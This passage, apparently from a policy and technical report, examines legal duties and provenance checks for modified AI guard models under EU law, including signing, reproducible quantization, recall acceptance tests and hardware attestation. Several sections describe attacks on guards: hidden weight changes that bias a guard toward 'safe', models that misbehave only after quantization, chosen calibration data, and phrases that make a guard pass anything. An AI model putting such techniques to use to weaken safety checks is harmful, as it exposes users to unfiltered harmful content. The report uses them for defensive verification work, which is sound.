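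Suppliers who make components available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Other open models are probably exempt too, although the amended text leaves some doubt. The duty now mentions AI models separately from components, while the exemption still covers only "tools, services, processes, or components", so a strict reader could conclude that no open model is exempt. But if models weren't components, lawmakers would have had no reason to exclude general-purpose models from the exemption.

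C can't use the exemption because it sells access, even if the underlying guard is free. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) explains that components offered for a price don't qualify, though posting a component on an open repository doesn't count as charging for it. Whether A and B can use the exemption depends on the kind of model and its licence.

### Is a guard a general-purpose model?

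The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies this definition. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, images or video. Some models qualify without meeting these criteria, and others meet them but are still excluded. For example, PYMNTS says a model trained to transcribe speech is too specialized to qualify, however much computing its training used.

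Most guards built on general models easily pass the computing test if the general model's training counts. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Llama Guard 3-8B is built on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7 × 10²³ operations.

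Generality is therefore what matters, and the two guards differ in it. Llama Guard only labels messages, so it resembles the transcription model. gpt-oss-safeguard is a closer case because it can apply any policy that someone writes and explain its reasoning, and OpenAI made it from a general model. OpenAI tells people to use the general gpt-oss models for other work, but that doesn't settle the question, because the Act's definition applies regardless of how a developer places the model on the market. A better test would be to run gpt-oss-safeguard and its parent model on ordinary tasks such as translation, arithmetic and summarizing. If the guard did nearly as well as its parent, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the guard lacked generality.

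Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is large. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses a third of the computing used to train the original. If that figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models in the Act's "systemic risk" class, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3-8B on 50,000 messages of 200 tokens each would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly half a million times fewer than a third of the original training computing. Quantization normally involves no further training, so B would be far below the threshold.

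The threshold is a poor measure of safety. An experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that even a little fine-tuning may damage a guard. The Commission wanted to spare small developers from documenting whole models they hadn't built, and even a modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the changes. This approach is sensible for a rule about generality, but it doesn't cover the most likely ways of damaging a guard.

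It is also unclear who must document a smaller change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible, even though the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell that provider what they changed. An exception may apply when the modifier markets the result under its own name. If so, a modifier who renames a general-purpose model could take on more responsibility than one who changes it and keeps the old name, which would give modifiers a reason to copy the original model card.

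### Is the licence free and open source?

Under the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by Orrick, a licence is free and open source only if it gives people the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Developers may still require credit for the original developer and add reasonable, specific restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights.

Meta's licences fail this test because they require companies with very many users to get separate permission. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* lists such user thresholds among the terms that disqualify a licence. A second problem is that Meta excludes EU companies from Llama 4's multimodal models. OpenAI's guard passes because Apache 2.0 grants all four rights and OpenAI's short usage policy removes none of them.

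| | Llama Guard 3 and 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a general-purpose model? | Probably not | Uncertain |
| Is its licence free and open source? | No | Yes |
| Does the exemption in Article 25(4) apply? | No | Only if the guard isn't general-purpose |

Meta does not qualify for the exemption because of its licence, and OpenAI may not because of its model. The guidelines are not binding and were written for the Act's separate rules on general-purpose models. A court could interpret the same words differently in Article 25(4), but it would need a reason to.

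According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if a developer explicitly excludes use in the EU, a company that brings the model there anyway becomes its provider. Meta excludes EU companies but still allows sales into the EU from outside, so if Llama Guard 4 were general-purpose after all, C and Meta could each argue that the other was the provider.

### Chains without contracts

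Read literally, Article 25(4) would require Meta to make a written agreement with the maker of every high-risk product that contains Llama Guard, including companies that downloaded it from someone else's page. Schnurr (2026) examines this problem in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper written for the think tank CERRE in June, before the Omnibus became law. The amended text still does not resolve it.

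The paper describes three supply chains. In one, a company builds a high-risk system on a general chatbot that runs on another company's model. In another, a cloud company hosts a model and the customer fine-tunes it with data from elsewhere. In the third, AI agents use several models and call outside web services while they work. The owner of a web service may never learn that a high-risk system has used it, and can hardly sign an agreement beforehand.

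Schnurr finds that the AI Act provides for agreements between the high-risk provider and each of its suppliers, but largely doesn't address what suppliers owe one another. A provider also can't make an agreement with a company it can't identify. Schnurr proposes passing information along the existing chain of contracts, so the provider would ask its direct supplier, who would ask its own supplier, and so on. A supplier with no direct contract concerning the high-risk system would owe nothing under Article 25(4). Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses of their products, but they couldn't rely on that exclusion if they knew about and accepted a high-risk use.

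This would work well between D and C. Schnurr wants their agreement to cover both what C must volunteer and what D can request. D can't ask about a new template if it doesn't know that C has changed it. Schnurr also proposes choosing how to share information based on how sensitive it is. C could publish the guard's purpose, give D the test results in confidence, and show its secret template only to a regulator or an independent checker.

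Further up the chain, C downloaded B's file under a public licence, and B never agreed to answer questions. B got A's file on the same terms. Schnurr's proposal would therefore excuse A and B, and C would have to find out for itself what it was running. This is reasonable for recall, which C can test because it has the file. It works less well for facts that testing can't easily reveal, such as which languages and kinds of message A left out of the training data.

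Schnurr also warns that cooperation may fail after a serious incident, when it is needed most. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report and investigate such incidents, but suppliers must help only as far as Article 25(4) requires. The paper therefore recommends that contracts specify in advance what happens if a supplier can't or won't provide information, and that regulators create a fallback for when contracts fail. Schnurr asks the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, for guidance on what suppliers should share under each requirement and which requests they may refuse.

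Companies that supply AI would benefit from the narrow reading of their duties. Apple and Microsoft, both CERRE members, gave support or input to the series, although CERRE states that the views are the author's own. The practical argument is still sound, because no company could fulfil a duty to sign agreements with strangers. But lawmakers could also close the gap without a contract, by requiring anyone who publishes a modified model commercially to describe the change.

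### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software on the EU market and any remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for the bodies that assess products have applied since 11 June 2026, and the duty to report faults since 11 September 2026. Most of the other rules apply from 11 December 2027.

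If D sells a phone app, D is a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 13 will require D to take due care that third-party components, including free ones, don't weaken the app's security. For an ordinary software library, D might check for known vulnerabilities, see whether the maintainers still release security updates, and run its own tests. D must also keep a list of at least the app's main components. If D finds a vulnerability in one of them, it must tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. The AI Act doesn't require modifiers to report vulnerabilities upstream in this way. D's duty to report would do little good if B's page had no contact address.

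The reporting duty covers severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of either, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident. These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

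The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover free software that nobody supplies commercially, so B should be exempt if B is a hobbyist. Lighter rules apply to "open-source software stewards", organizations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators, and report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help develop, but regulators can't fine them. ROOST might qualify if it supports particular guards over the long term. Merely hosting other people's files on an open repository doesn't make a site a seller of them.

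A guard on its own may not be covered, because the Act defines software as computer code and a file of weights is a list of numbers. This argument would not help D much, because an app that contains both the weights and the code to run them is plainly software. C has a better case, since the Act generally doesn't cover standalone cloud services. C's checks could count as part of D's app if C built them under D's responsibility, but that hardly describes a standard service with 50 customers.

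Those who modify a product can also become manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act. In a paper on modifications, Schnurr notes that the Act's definition of a substantial modification has the same structure as the AI Act's. Under draft Commission guidance, it matters whether an update opens new ways to attack a product or makes a known risk more likely. A company that sold a compressed guard model might meet these criteria if compression made the model easier to trick.

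### Is a missed message a security fault?

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. In the hypothetical case, the user described their distress honestly and the guard made a mistake, so nobody exploited a weakness. The duty to report a vulnerability applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it.

Article 15 of the AI Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the European Union's amendments, a high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement, but not the other two. A guard model could therefore meet the legal requirement for cybersecurity and still miss 30 percent of harmful messages.

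Other failures of a guard are much closer to security faults:

| What happens | Is it a security fault? |
|---|---|
| The guard misses an honest message about self-harm | Probably not |
| Someone finds a phrase that makes the guard pass any message | Arguably |
| The guard misses a hidden instruction telling an AI agent to send out passwords | Probably |
| An attacker replaces the guard's file with a weakened one | Yes |

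The second case is the hardest. EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include harm to a system's users and to other people, so a phrase that reliably defeats a guard could be an exploitable weakness. But every guard can be fooled by some wording, and treating each example as a vulnerability would give regulators more reports than they could handle. A workable test might be whether the manufacturer can fix the specific fault. Code that fails open, like Mozilla.ai's for Llama Guard, has a definite flaw that an attacker could trigger on purpose and an engineer could repair quickly, whereas a guard that recognizes 70 percent of harmful messages instead of 85 has no single flaw to repair.

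This matters for B's conversion because neither Act usually covers a general loss of recall. Such a loss is usually too ordinary to count as a security fault under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the AI Act regulates accuracy only in high-risk systems. For an ordinary chat service, nobody has to measure the loss before a user is harmed, and compensation rules apply only afterwards.

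## Proving how a modified model was made

Publishers can sign model files so that users can check who released them and whether anyone has altered them since. In the invented case, a signature from B would show that B released the 4-bit guard, but not that B made it from A's guard. To check that, someone has to repeat B's conversion and compare the results. In a 2026 survey of 198 popular repositories of converted models, none had a complete record of how to repeat the conversion.

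### What a signature proves

A hash lets C check that its copy of a file matches the one B published, but an attacker who replaced the file on B's page could also replace the hash beside it. A digital signature addresses this problem. B keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. B's software uses the secret key to turn the file's hash into a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the hash. An attacker without the secret key can't produce a signature that passes this check.

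C still needs to know which public key is B's. Sigstore, an open-source project, links signatures to accounts that people already have. To check a model with the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a person names the identity they expect and the login provider that confirms it. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the project also aims for transparency, and signatures go into a public log called Rekor. If an attacker stole A's login and signed a weakened guard, the signature would pass the check, but A could find the unfamiliar entry in the log.

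Models usually consist of several files. Under the model-signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the signer puts the files' hashes in one list and signs the list. If A signed its release this way, the signature could cover both A's model card and A's weights. B's page, which has A's card next to different weights, would then fail a check against A's identity. C would have to run the check to learn that it hadn't found A's release.

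*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the signing software in April 2025. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in NGC, its catalogue. Its *Model Signature Verification* explains how users can confirm that NVIDIA published a model and that nobody has tampered with it. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, reports that Google's Kaggle is also adopting the standard.

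For example, a valid signature on NVIDIA's guard model, which is based on Google's Gemma 3, would show that NVIDIA released the files but would not be evidence that NVIDIA started from Gemma.

### Why B's signature doesn't lead back to A

A's 16-bit file and B's 4-bit file have unrelated hashes even if B converted A's file perfectly. A can sign one hash and B the other, but nobody can tell from the two signatures whether B's file came from A's. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest modifier could hide a flaw in the converted file and the modifier's signature would still be valid.

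B could also sign a statement that it converted A's file. The signature would make it hard for B to deny making the statement later, which would help anyone who sued B over a false description, but the statement could still be false. Tools that compare weights, like modelDNA, can show that two files are closely related, but even files with a similarity of 0.998 could differ by a few deliberate changes.

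### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what a product contains, usually in the CycloneDX or SPDX format. Both formats now cover models and datasets. A guideline from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2025), requires at least CycloneDX 1.6 or SPDX 3.0.1. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with agencies from many other countries, sets a baseline for software in general.

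The main official guidance on AI, published in May 2026, recommends a list with about fifty entries in seven groups (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The entries include a hash of each model, its producer, a description that covers its lineage, and the list author's signature. The guidance counts input and output filters as security controls, so D's list should mention the guard as a protective measure as well as a component. A list author without access to the model file should enter its hash as "unknown". D would have to do this for the guard it rents from C, unless C supplied the hash.

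The guidance isn't mandatory, and ANSSI expects it to change as AI develops, according to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, argue that a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum, and that entries such as "security controls" are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They describe practical use of these lists as "nascent", although several companies sell tools for making them and more than one major contractor claims to produce them internally.

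Software can generate a list automatically, but only from what the publisher has disclosed. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran one such tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average list scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. Every list had all the required entries, such as a serial number and a format version, but these give little information about the model. On average, the lists contained only 19.5 percent of the model-card information. The score measures whether an entry is filled in, not whether it is true, so if B copied A's card, the tool would copy A's claims into B's list, and that list might score well.

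### The IETF draft

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, wants developers to go beyond plain signatures. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes a path towards tamper-proof records about a model. Sharif (2026) makes a more detailed proposal in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF. Sharif proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each output of the finished model, with each record containing the hash of the one before it.

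The record for a quantized model would contain the hashes of the source weights and the result, the method, and the name and hash of the conversion program. It would also show how far each layer's rounded weights differ from the originals, so that users could reject a file with unusually large errors. Liu and Tsai find that the draft doesn't require any record of calibration data, the sample text that guides the rounding. They also find that a hash can identify the conversion program, but someone with a different kind of computer can't use the hash to build an equivalent program.

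The draft is one person's submission and has no formal backing from the IETF. A second version appeared in August 2026. Drafts expire after six months unless somebody renews them, so companies can use this draft's ideas but can't treat it as a standard.

### Repeating the conversion

Liu and Tsai describe a converted file with the formula

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E).

Q is the file that people download, and T is the conversion. W is the source weights, and θ is the recipe, including the number format for each part of the model. C is the calibration data. M is everything else in the file, such as the prompt template. E is the build environment, meaning the version of the conversion program, how it was compiled, and the type of processor. Anyone with all five inputs can repeat the conversion and compare the new file's hash with Q's.

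The environment affects the result because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds the product before subtracting, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. Compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs, use different methods on different machines. A conversion program searches for the scale factor that gives each block of weights the smallest error. When two scale factors give nearly equal errors, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the program selects, and the block's weights may then get different 4-bit codes.

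Liu and Tsai converted one model into four formats on an Apple computer and a Linux computer, using llama.cpp, a popular program for running and converting models. With the default settings, three of the four results differed between the machines. After they turned off the combined calculation with a single compiler setting, all four matched. With that setting, the converted model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the margin of error.

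They then checked how much publishers disclose. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with files in GGUF, llama.cpp's format, and dropped two that contained no weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded the build environment in the file or on the model card. Nineteen cards named the version of llama.cpp, and 18 of those came from two publishers' templates. But the source weights and any calibration data appeared to be available for 148 repositories, although for a fine-tuned model the available weights may be only its parent's. The number falls to 111 if the repository itself has to include a full-precision file.

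GGUF has no field for the build environment, which partly explains the zero. Even without that record, someone may be able to rebuild a file by guessing the environment and checking whether the hashes match. Liu and Tsai tried this on four general Qwen models from a publisher that discloses more than most. The table shows how many of each model's tensors (arrays of weights) matched exactly on a computer with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs.

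| Model | Tensors | 4-bit, from the card | 4-bit, details added | 8-bit, from the card | 8-bit, details added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 335 | 260 | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 335 | 260 | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 441 | 341 | 441 | 393 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 339 | 170 | 170 | 339 | 339 |

The cards left out two details, the full recipe and the compiler setting. They named a standard recipe, "Q4_K_M", but for the three Qwen3.5 models the publisher had stored some tensors more precisely than it prescribes. The default compiler setting was right on the x86 machine but not on the Apple one. With both details, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 and five on the Apple machine. The publisher had made the eighth file with an older version of llama.cpp whose build depends on the processor it is compiled on, and Liu and Tsai never found the right set-up.

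For one model, Liu and Tsai recalculated the importance scores for the weights from the same sample text the publisher had used for calibration. None of the 186 sets of scores exactly matched the publisher's, although the typical difference was only about 0.005 percent. Using the new scores changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the converted file. A publisher therefore has to supply the scores, because the sample text isn't enough to reproduce the file exactly.

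### Who checks the conversion

Liu and Tsai propose that modifiers sign a manifest of all five inputs. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and post signed results, whether or not they matched, in a public log that nobody can rewrite. C could then look up B's file without rebuilding it. The signing tools and logs already exist, but publishers don't yet record the necessary details.

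It would be cheaper to rebuild only a random sample of the file, but this works badly when somebody has altered very little. Suppose a file has N blocks, an attacker has changed m of them, and a checker rebuilds k. The chance of finding at least one changed block is roughly

1 − e^(−km/N).

If m of a model's N blocks are bad, the checker has to open about N/m blocks at random to expect to find a bad one, and about three times as many to be 95 percent sure of finding one. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. For 95 percent certainty, the checker would need to open about 810,000 blocks if an attacker changed 100 of them, or 95 percent of the file if the attacker changed only one. The checker may also have to download all the source weights to confirm that the sampled ones are genuine, so a full rebuild is usually the better choice.

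Accepting files that almost match is risky too. In one 4-bit model with 1.5 billion weights, the difference in compiler settings changed 0.22 percent of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could hide about two million small, randomly placed changes among such differences. They also made a targeted change that raised the score of one chosen word. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change.

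A guard's verdict depends on the scores of just two words, so this kind of change could be especially useful to an attacker. Liu and Tsai could raise a word's score by about 4 points. If an attacker could do this to "safe" on every message, the guard would pass any message for which the original probability of "unsafe" was below about 98 percent. Liu and Tsai didn't test guards, and their change failed on one of three prompts, but the result is a good reason to insist on an exact match. It also casts doubt on the error limits in Sharif's draft, which could let such a change through.

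Debian has shown that exact rebuilding can work on a large scale. After about a decade of work, more than 96 percent of the packages in one version of the system come out identical when testers build them twice under deliberately different conditions. Many of the remaining differences come from timestamps and folder names, which programmers can standardize, whereas in converted models the weights themselves differ. Debian's figure counts successful rebuilds and the survey's zero measures record-keeping, so the two aren't comparable. The closest equivalent is the figure of seven files out of eight, but that comes from a single, unusually open publisher.

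### A manifest for B's guard

B's manifest could look like this, with invented details and shortened hashes:

| Field | B's entry | How others would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | A's guard, version 1.0, hash 7c1e…09ab, signed by A | Check A's signature and get the same files |
| Source weights (W) | 16-bit GGUF file, hash 52d0…e7f3, made from A's release with the converter in llama.cpp b10448 | Repeat the first step, from A's format to GGUF |
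| Recipe (θ) | Q4_K_M, with a list of every tensor's format | Round each tensor as B did |
| Calibration (C) | Attached file of importance scores, hash e09b…4d16, made from 500 sample messages | Use B's exact scores and look at what B sampled |
| Other components (M) | A's tokenizer and prompt template, unchanged, with a hash for each | Confirm that B didn't alter the template |
| Environment (E) | llama.cpp b10448, gcc 14, x86 processor, combined calculation off | Build an equivalent conversion program |
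| Result (Q) | Whole file, hash b83f…216c; weights only, hash 19a4…70de | Identify the download and compare the rebuild |
| Signature | B's account and login provider, 3 November 2026 | Confirm who made these claims, and when |

The result needs two hashes because llama.cpp writes the location of the calibration file on B's computer into the converted file. A perfect rebuild in a different folder would therefore have a different hash for the whole file.

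Conversion software could fill in almost everything except B's identity. Liu and Tsai want llama.cpp to record its version and build settings and to turn off the combined calculation by default. A proposal to change that default was still open in September 2026.

Somebody also has to rebuild the file, and few volunteers would bother with one that has 15 downloads. A has more reason to, because its name is on B's page. The work doesn't need a data centre, since Liu and Tsai rebuilt theirs on two ordinary machines. A repository could also rebuild each converted file when someone uploads it and mark it if the two copies match.

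### What a matching rebuild leaves open

If B's file matched the rebuild, investigators would know that B had made the conversion it described, but not whether the guard still worked, because a rebuild reproduces any loss of recall. Debian's faulty OpenSSL could likewise have passed a rebuild check in 2007, since the harmful change was in the source code that Debian published. B's manifest also wouldn't include C's template, so investigators would still need to run the same messages through both files and both templates.

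A harmful source file also passes the check. Researchers have designed models that behave well at full precision and badly after an honest conversion, and Sharif cites a success rate of 88.7 percent for an attack of this kind. Liu and Tsai ran the published code for one such attack on a small model and couldn't get it to work, so these attacks may be harder than that figure suggests. B could also choose calibration messages that make the guard worse at recognizing self-harm. The manifest would show which importance scores B used, but a person would still have to judge whether the messages used to compute them were suitable.

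The evidence for rebuilding comes from general chatbots and a single conversion program that runs on ordinary processors. Liu and Tsai didn't test GPTQ, the method Red Hat AI used for Llama Guard 4. They think methods that run on graphics processors may not give identical results. For those methods, a trusted execution environment could sign a statement of which program ran on which files.

### Fine-tuning

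A training run is harder to repeat than a conversion because each update to the weights builds on the one before, so a rounding difference in the first step affects all the later ones. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), developers can make training repeatable on one type of machine with one software version, but generally can't guarantee identical results on other setups.

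Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) show in *OPEN-1B* that it is possible to prove how a model was made if the developer plans for it. They trained a general model of 1.6 billion weights with software that does every sum in the same order on every type of processor, which makes training somewhat slower. They also fixed the order of the training data and saved the model every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary computer and check that the result is identical. Repeating the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps.

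Fine-tuning a guard is a much smaller job. Training Llama Guard 3-8B on 50,000 short messages, as in the earlier example, would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A data-centre processor can do 100 trillion operations a second, so it would finish in less than an hour and a half. According to Donaghy and colleagues, most training software has a deterministic mode that gives the same result every time on the same machine. Someone with B's hardware and software could therefore probably repeat the whole run.

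The training data may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. If B fine-tuned the guard on messages from patients, B couldn't publish them to let strangers repeat the run. An auditor bound by confidentiality could repeat it instead, and the manifest could contain a hash of the data to show that B hadn't swapped it.

B could avoid part of the problem by training a LoRA adapter, which leaves A's weights unchanged. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using adapters with about 8 million weights for models with 400 million. If B published the adapter separately, anyone could merge it with A's signed weights, using the software named in the manifest, and compare the result with B's finished guard. They would see exactly what B had added without repeating the training or reading the patients'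 messages.

When the training data is public, a record of it can help explain a guard's faults. Alderete and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged between 27 and 66 percent of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, while a larger general model wrongly flagged only 2 to 3 percent. Replaying the training exactly would only have reproduced these false alarms. But Alderete and colleagues also examined the public dataset they used and found that it contained 3,363 unsafe prompts twice. They think this may have made the classifiers too quick to flag prompts as unsafe.

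## Proving how a modified guard behaves and that it ran

B can show that its guard still performs well by comparing it with A's original on enough messages. C can show that a specific guard checked a given message by running the guard on hardware that signs a record of the check. The two claims need separate evidence. Even if B's guard does well in the test, C might run a different file, and a signed record that C ran B's file on every message wouldn't show whether that file missed half of the harmful ones.

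### An acceptance test for a derivative

A test with 200 harmful messages would reveal a 15-point fall in recall, but it can't show that a conversion is harmless. An ordinary comparison assumes that two guards are equally good unless the results provide enough evidence against it. Small tests rarely provide enough, so the modifier who tests least is the most likely to report "no significant difference". An acceptance test instead assumes that the modified guard has lost too much recall, and the modifier has to disprove it.

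B first picks the smallest loss that would be unacceptable, say 3 points. B also decides that a derivative which has really lost 3 points should pass only 5 percent of the time, and that one as good as the original should pass 80 percent of the time. If A's recall is 85 percent and each guard gets its own random sample of harmful prompts, the number of prompts for each guard is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.03² ≈ 1,750.

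The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for 5 and 80 percent. The margin is squared, so halving it quadruples the number of prompts needed.

B has both files and can run the same prompts through each. Only the prompts on which the guards disagree then affect the comparison, and the share of disagreements replaces 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 in the formula. This usually saves a lot of work:

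| Loss to rule out | Separate prompts, per guard | Same prompts, 10% disagreement | Same prompts, 5% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 630 | 250 | 125 |
| 3 points | 1,750 | 690 | 340 |
| 2 points | 3,940 | 1,550 | 770 |
| 1 point | 15,770 | 6,180 | 3,090 |

These numbers hold only if the derivative has lost nothing. A conversion that really loses 0.8 points, like Red Hat AI's, is closer to the limit and would need about 640 shared prompts instead of 340.

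Suppose B runs 1,000 harmful prompts through both files. A's file flags 850 and B's flags 842, because B's file misses 29 that A's catches and catches 21 that A's misses. The estimated loss is 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about √50/1,000, or 0.7 points. The highest plausible loss is 0.8 + 1.645 × 0.7, or about 2 points, so B's guard passes. With the same proportions on only 200 prompts, the standard error would be 1.6 points and the highest plausible loss 3.4, so the guard would fail for lack of evidence.

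Overall recall can hide a large drop in one category. If messages about self-harm make up 5 percent of the prompts, recall on them could fall from 85 to 25 percent while overall recall fell by only 3 points. But if B tested all fourteen of Llama Guard 3's categories separately, a derivative as good as the original would usually fail at least one test. It would pass each test 80 percent of the time, but all fourteen only about 4 percent of the time if the results are independent. Giving it an 80 percent chance of passing all fourteen would take about 800 shared prompts per category, or 11,200 in all, even if the two models disagreed on only 5 percent of them. B could more realistically run separate tests only for self-harm and one or two other dangerous categories.

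B also needs a test for false alarms. Ruling out a rise in the false alarm rate from 5 to 7 percent would take about 1,470 harmless messages per guard if each guard is tested on a separate sample.

B should publish the margin and the choice of messages before running the test, since it's easy to choose a generous margin after seeing the results. Every modifier should compare its guard with A's original. If each compared its file only with the previous one, three conversions in a row could each lose 2 points and pass, leaving the last guard 6 points worse than A's. C would have to repeat the test with its own template.

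### Signed test results

Even with a well-designed test, C and D must trust B to have run it and reported the right numbers. A trusted execution environment can remove much of that reliance. This is a protected part of a computer that other software on the machine can't read or alter. When it loads a program, the hardware computes a hash of the code, called a measurement. It then uses a secret key to sign the measurement and the program's reported result. Anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compare the measurement with a hash of the published code.

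*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to model cards. Its program loads a model and a test set, hashes both, computes the accuracy, and has the hardware sign the hashes and the result. The output follows the format of the test-score entries on Hugging Face's model cards. If A had published its recall this way and B had copied the card, anyone who compared hashes would have seen that the score belonged to a different file.

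*Attestable Audits* adds signed records for the steps before and after the test. The protected environment can first quantize a model and sign the hashes of the original and the result. This links the two files, which B's own signature can't do. For the test, an auditor uploads encrypted messages and the model's provider uploads an encrypted model, and neither sees the other's material. A could therefore test B's guard on messages that B had no chance to train on. Later, when a user sends a prompt, the environment signs a record that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the test result.

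That prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without graphics processors. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor with its own protected mode. It can also produce a signed record of fine-tuning without revealing the training data, which would help a modifier who trained a guard on patients' messages. Large datasets stay on an unprotected disk, and the training program reads them in random order. The software therefore hashes each example with its position number as the program reads it, and multiplies the hashes. The product doesn't depend on the reading order, but it changes if somebody edits an example or swaps the positions of two.

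On suitable hardware, a signed test takes little longer than an unsigned one. Hashing and signing added no more than 0.35 percent to the running time for Duddu and colleagues' small classifiers, which had up to 15 million weights. When Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, the signed test took 7.9 minutes and the unsigned one 7.7. With the questions kept on disk, the times were 8.8 and 7.8 minutes. Quantizing the same model with a signed record took 813 seconds, 39 more than without one.

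These comparisons leave out the slowdown from the protected mode. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured it on an H100 running an 8-billion-weight Llama model. With 64 requests at once, the H100 produced 943 tokens a second in protected mode and 971 without it, a loss of under 3 percent. With a single request, the loss was 15 percent.

Without a graphics processor, the cost is much higher. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* handled 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. At those rates, a guard test of 500,000 tokens would cost $29 instead of 60 cents. B might accept that price, but the test would also take more than three days.

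Signing individual verdicts is harder to do efficiently, because a guard does so little work on each message. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests, a single signed reply from Llama took 43 seconds instead of 15, mostly because the software hashed the whole model first. Over a session of 50 questions, the same work raised the total only from 227 to 256 seconds. A host could avoid most of this delay by hashing the guard once at start-up. Duddu and colleagues suggest another way to save time, in which the hardware certifies a signing key once and ordinary software then signs every result with it. For their smallest model, this cut the signing time from 29 to 0.2 milliseconds.

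A signed score doesn't prevent selective reporting. B could privately run the guard on ten sets of messages and publish only the best result, unless A or someone else had named the set beforehand.

The hardware may also fail to stop C from tampering with the guard if C owns the machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between processor and memory, from the threats they consider, but an owner could attempt them. If C rents its machines from a large cloud company, C is much less likely to tamper with them physically, and D has to trust the cloud company and the chip maker instead.

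D also needs software that can read the record. According to *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), every type of protected hardware has its own evidence format and needs its own checking code. The paper proposes that each record identify a small checking program, which the recipient's computer downloads and runs in isolation. The recipient must still decide whether to trust that program, but no longer needs to install separate software for each type of hardware.

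### Proof that a guard ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, consider developers who advertise a guard and then skip it or set it up wrongly. Users of an AI agent online normally can't tell. The proposed proof works as follows:

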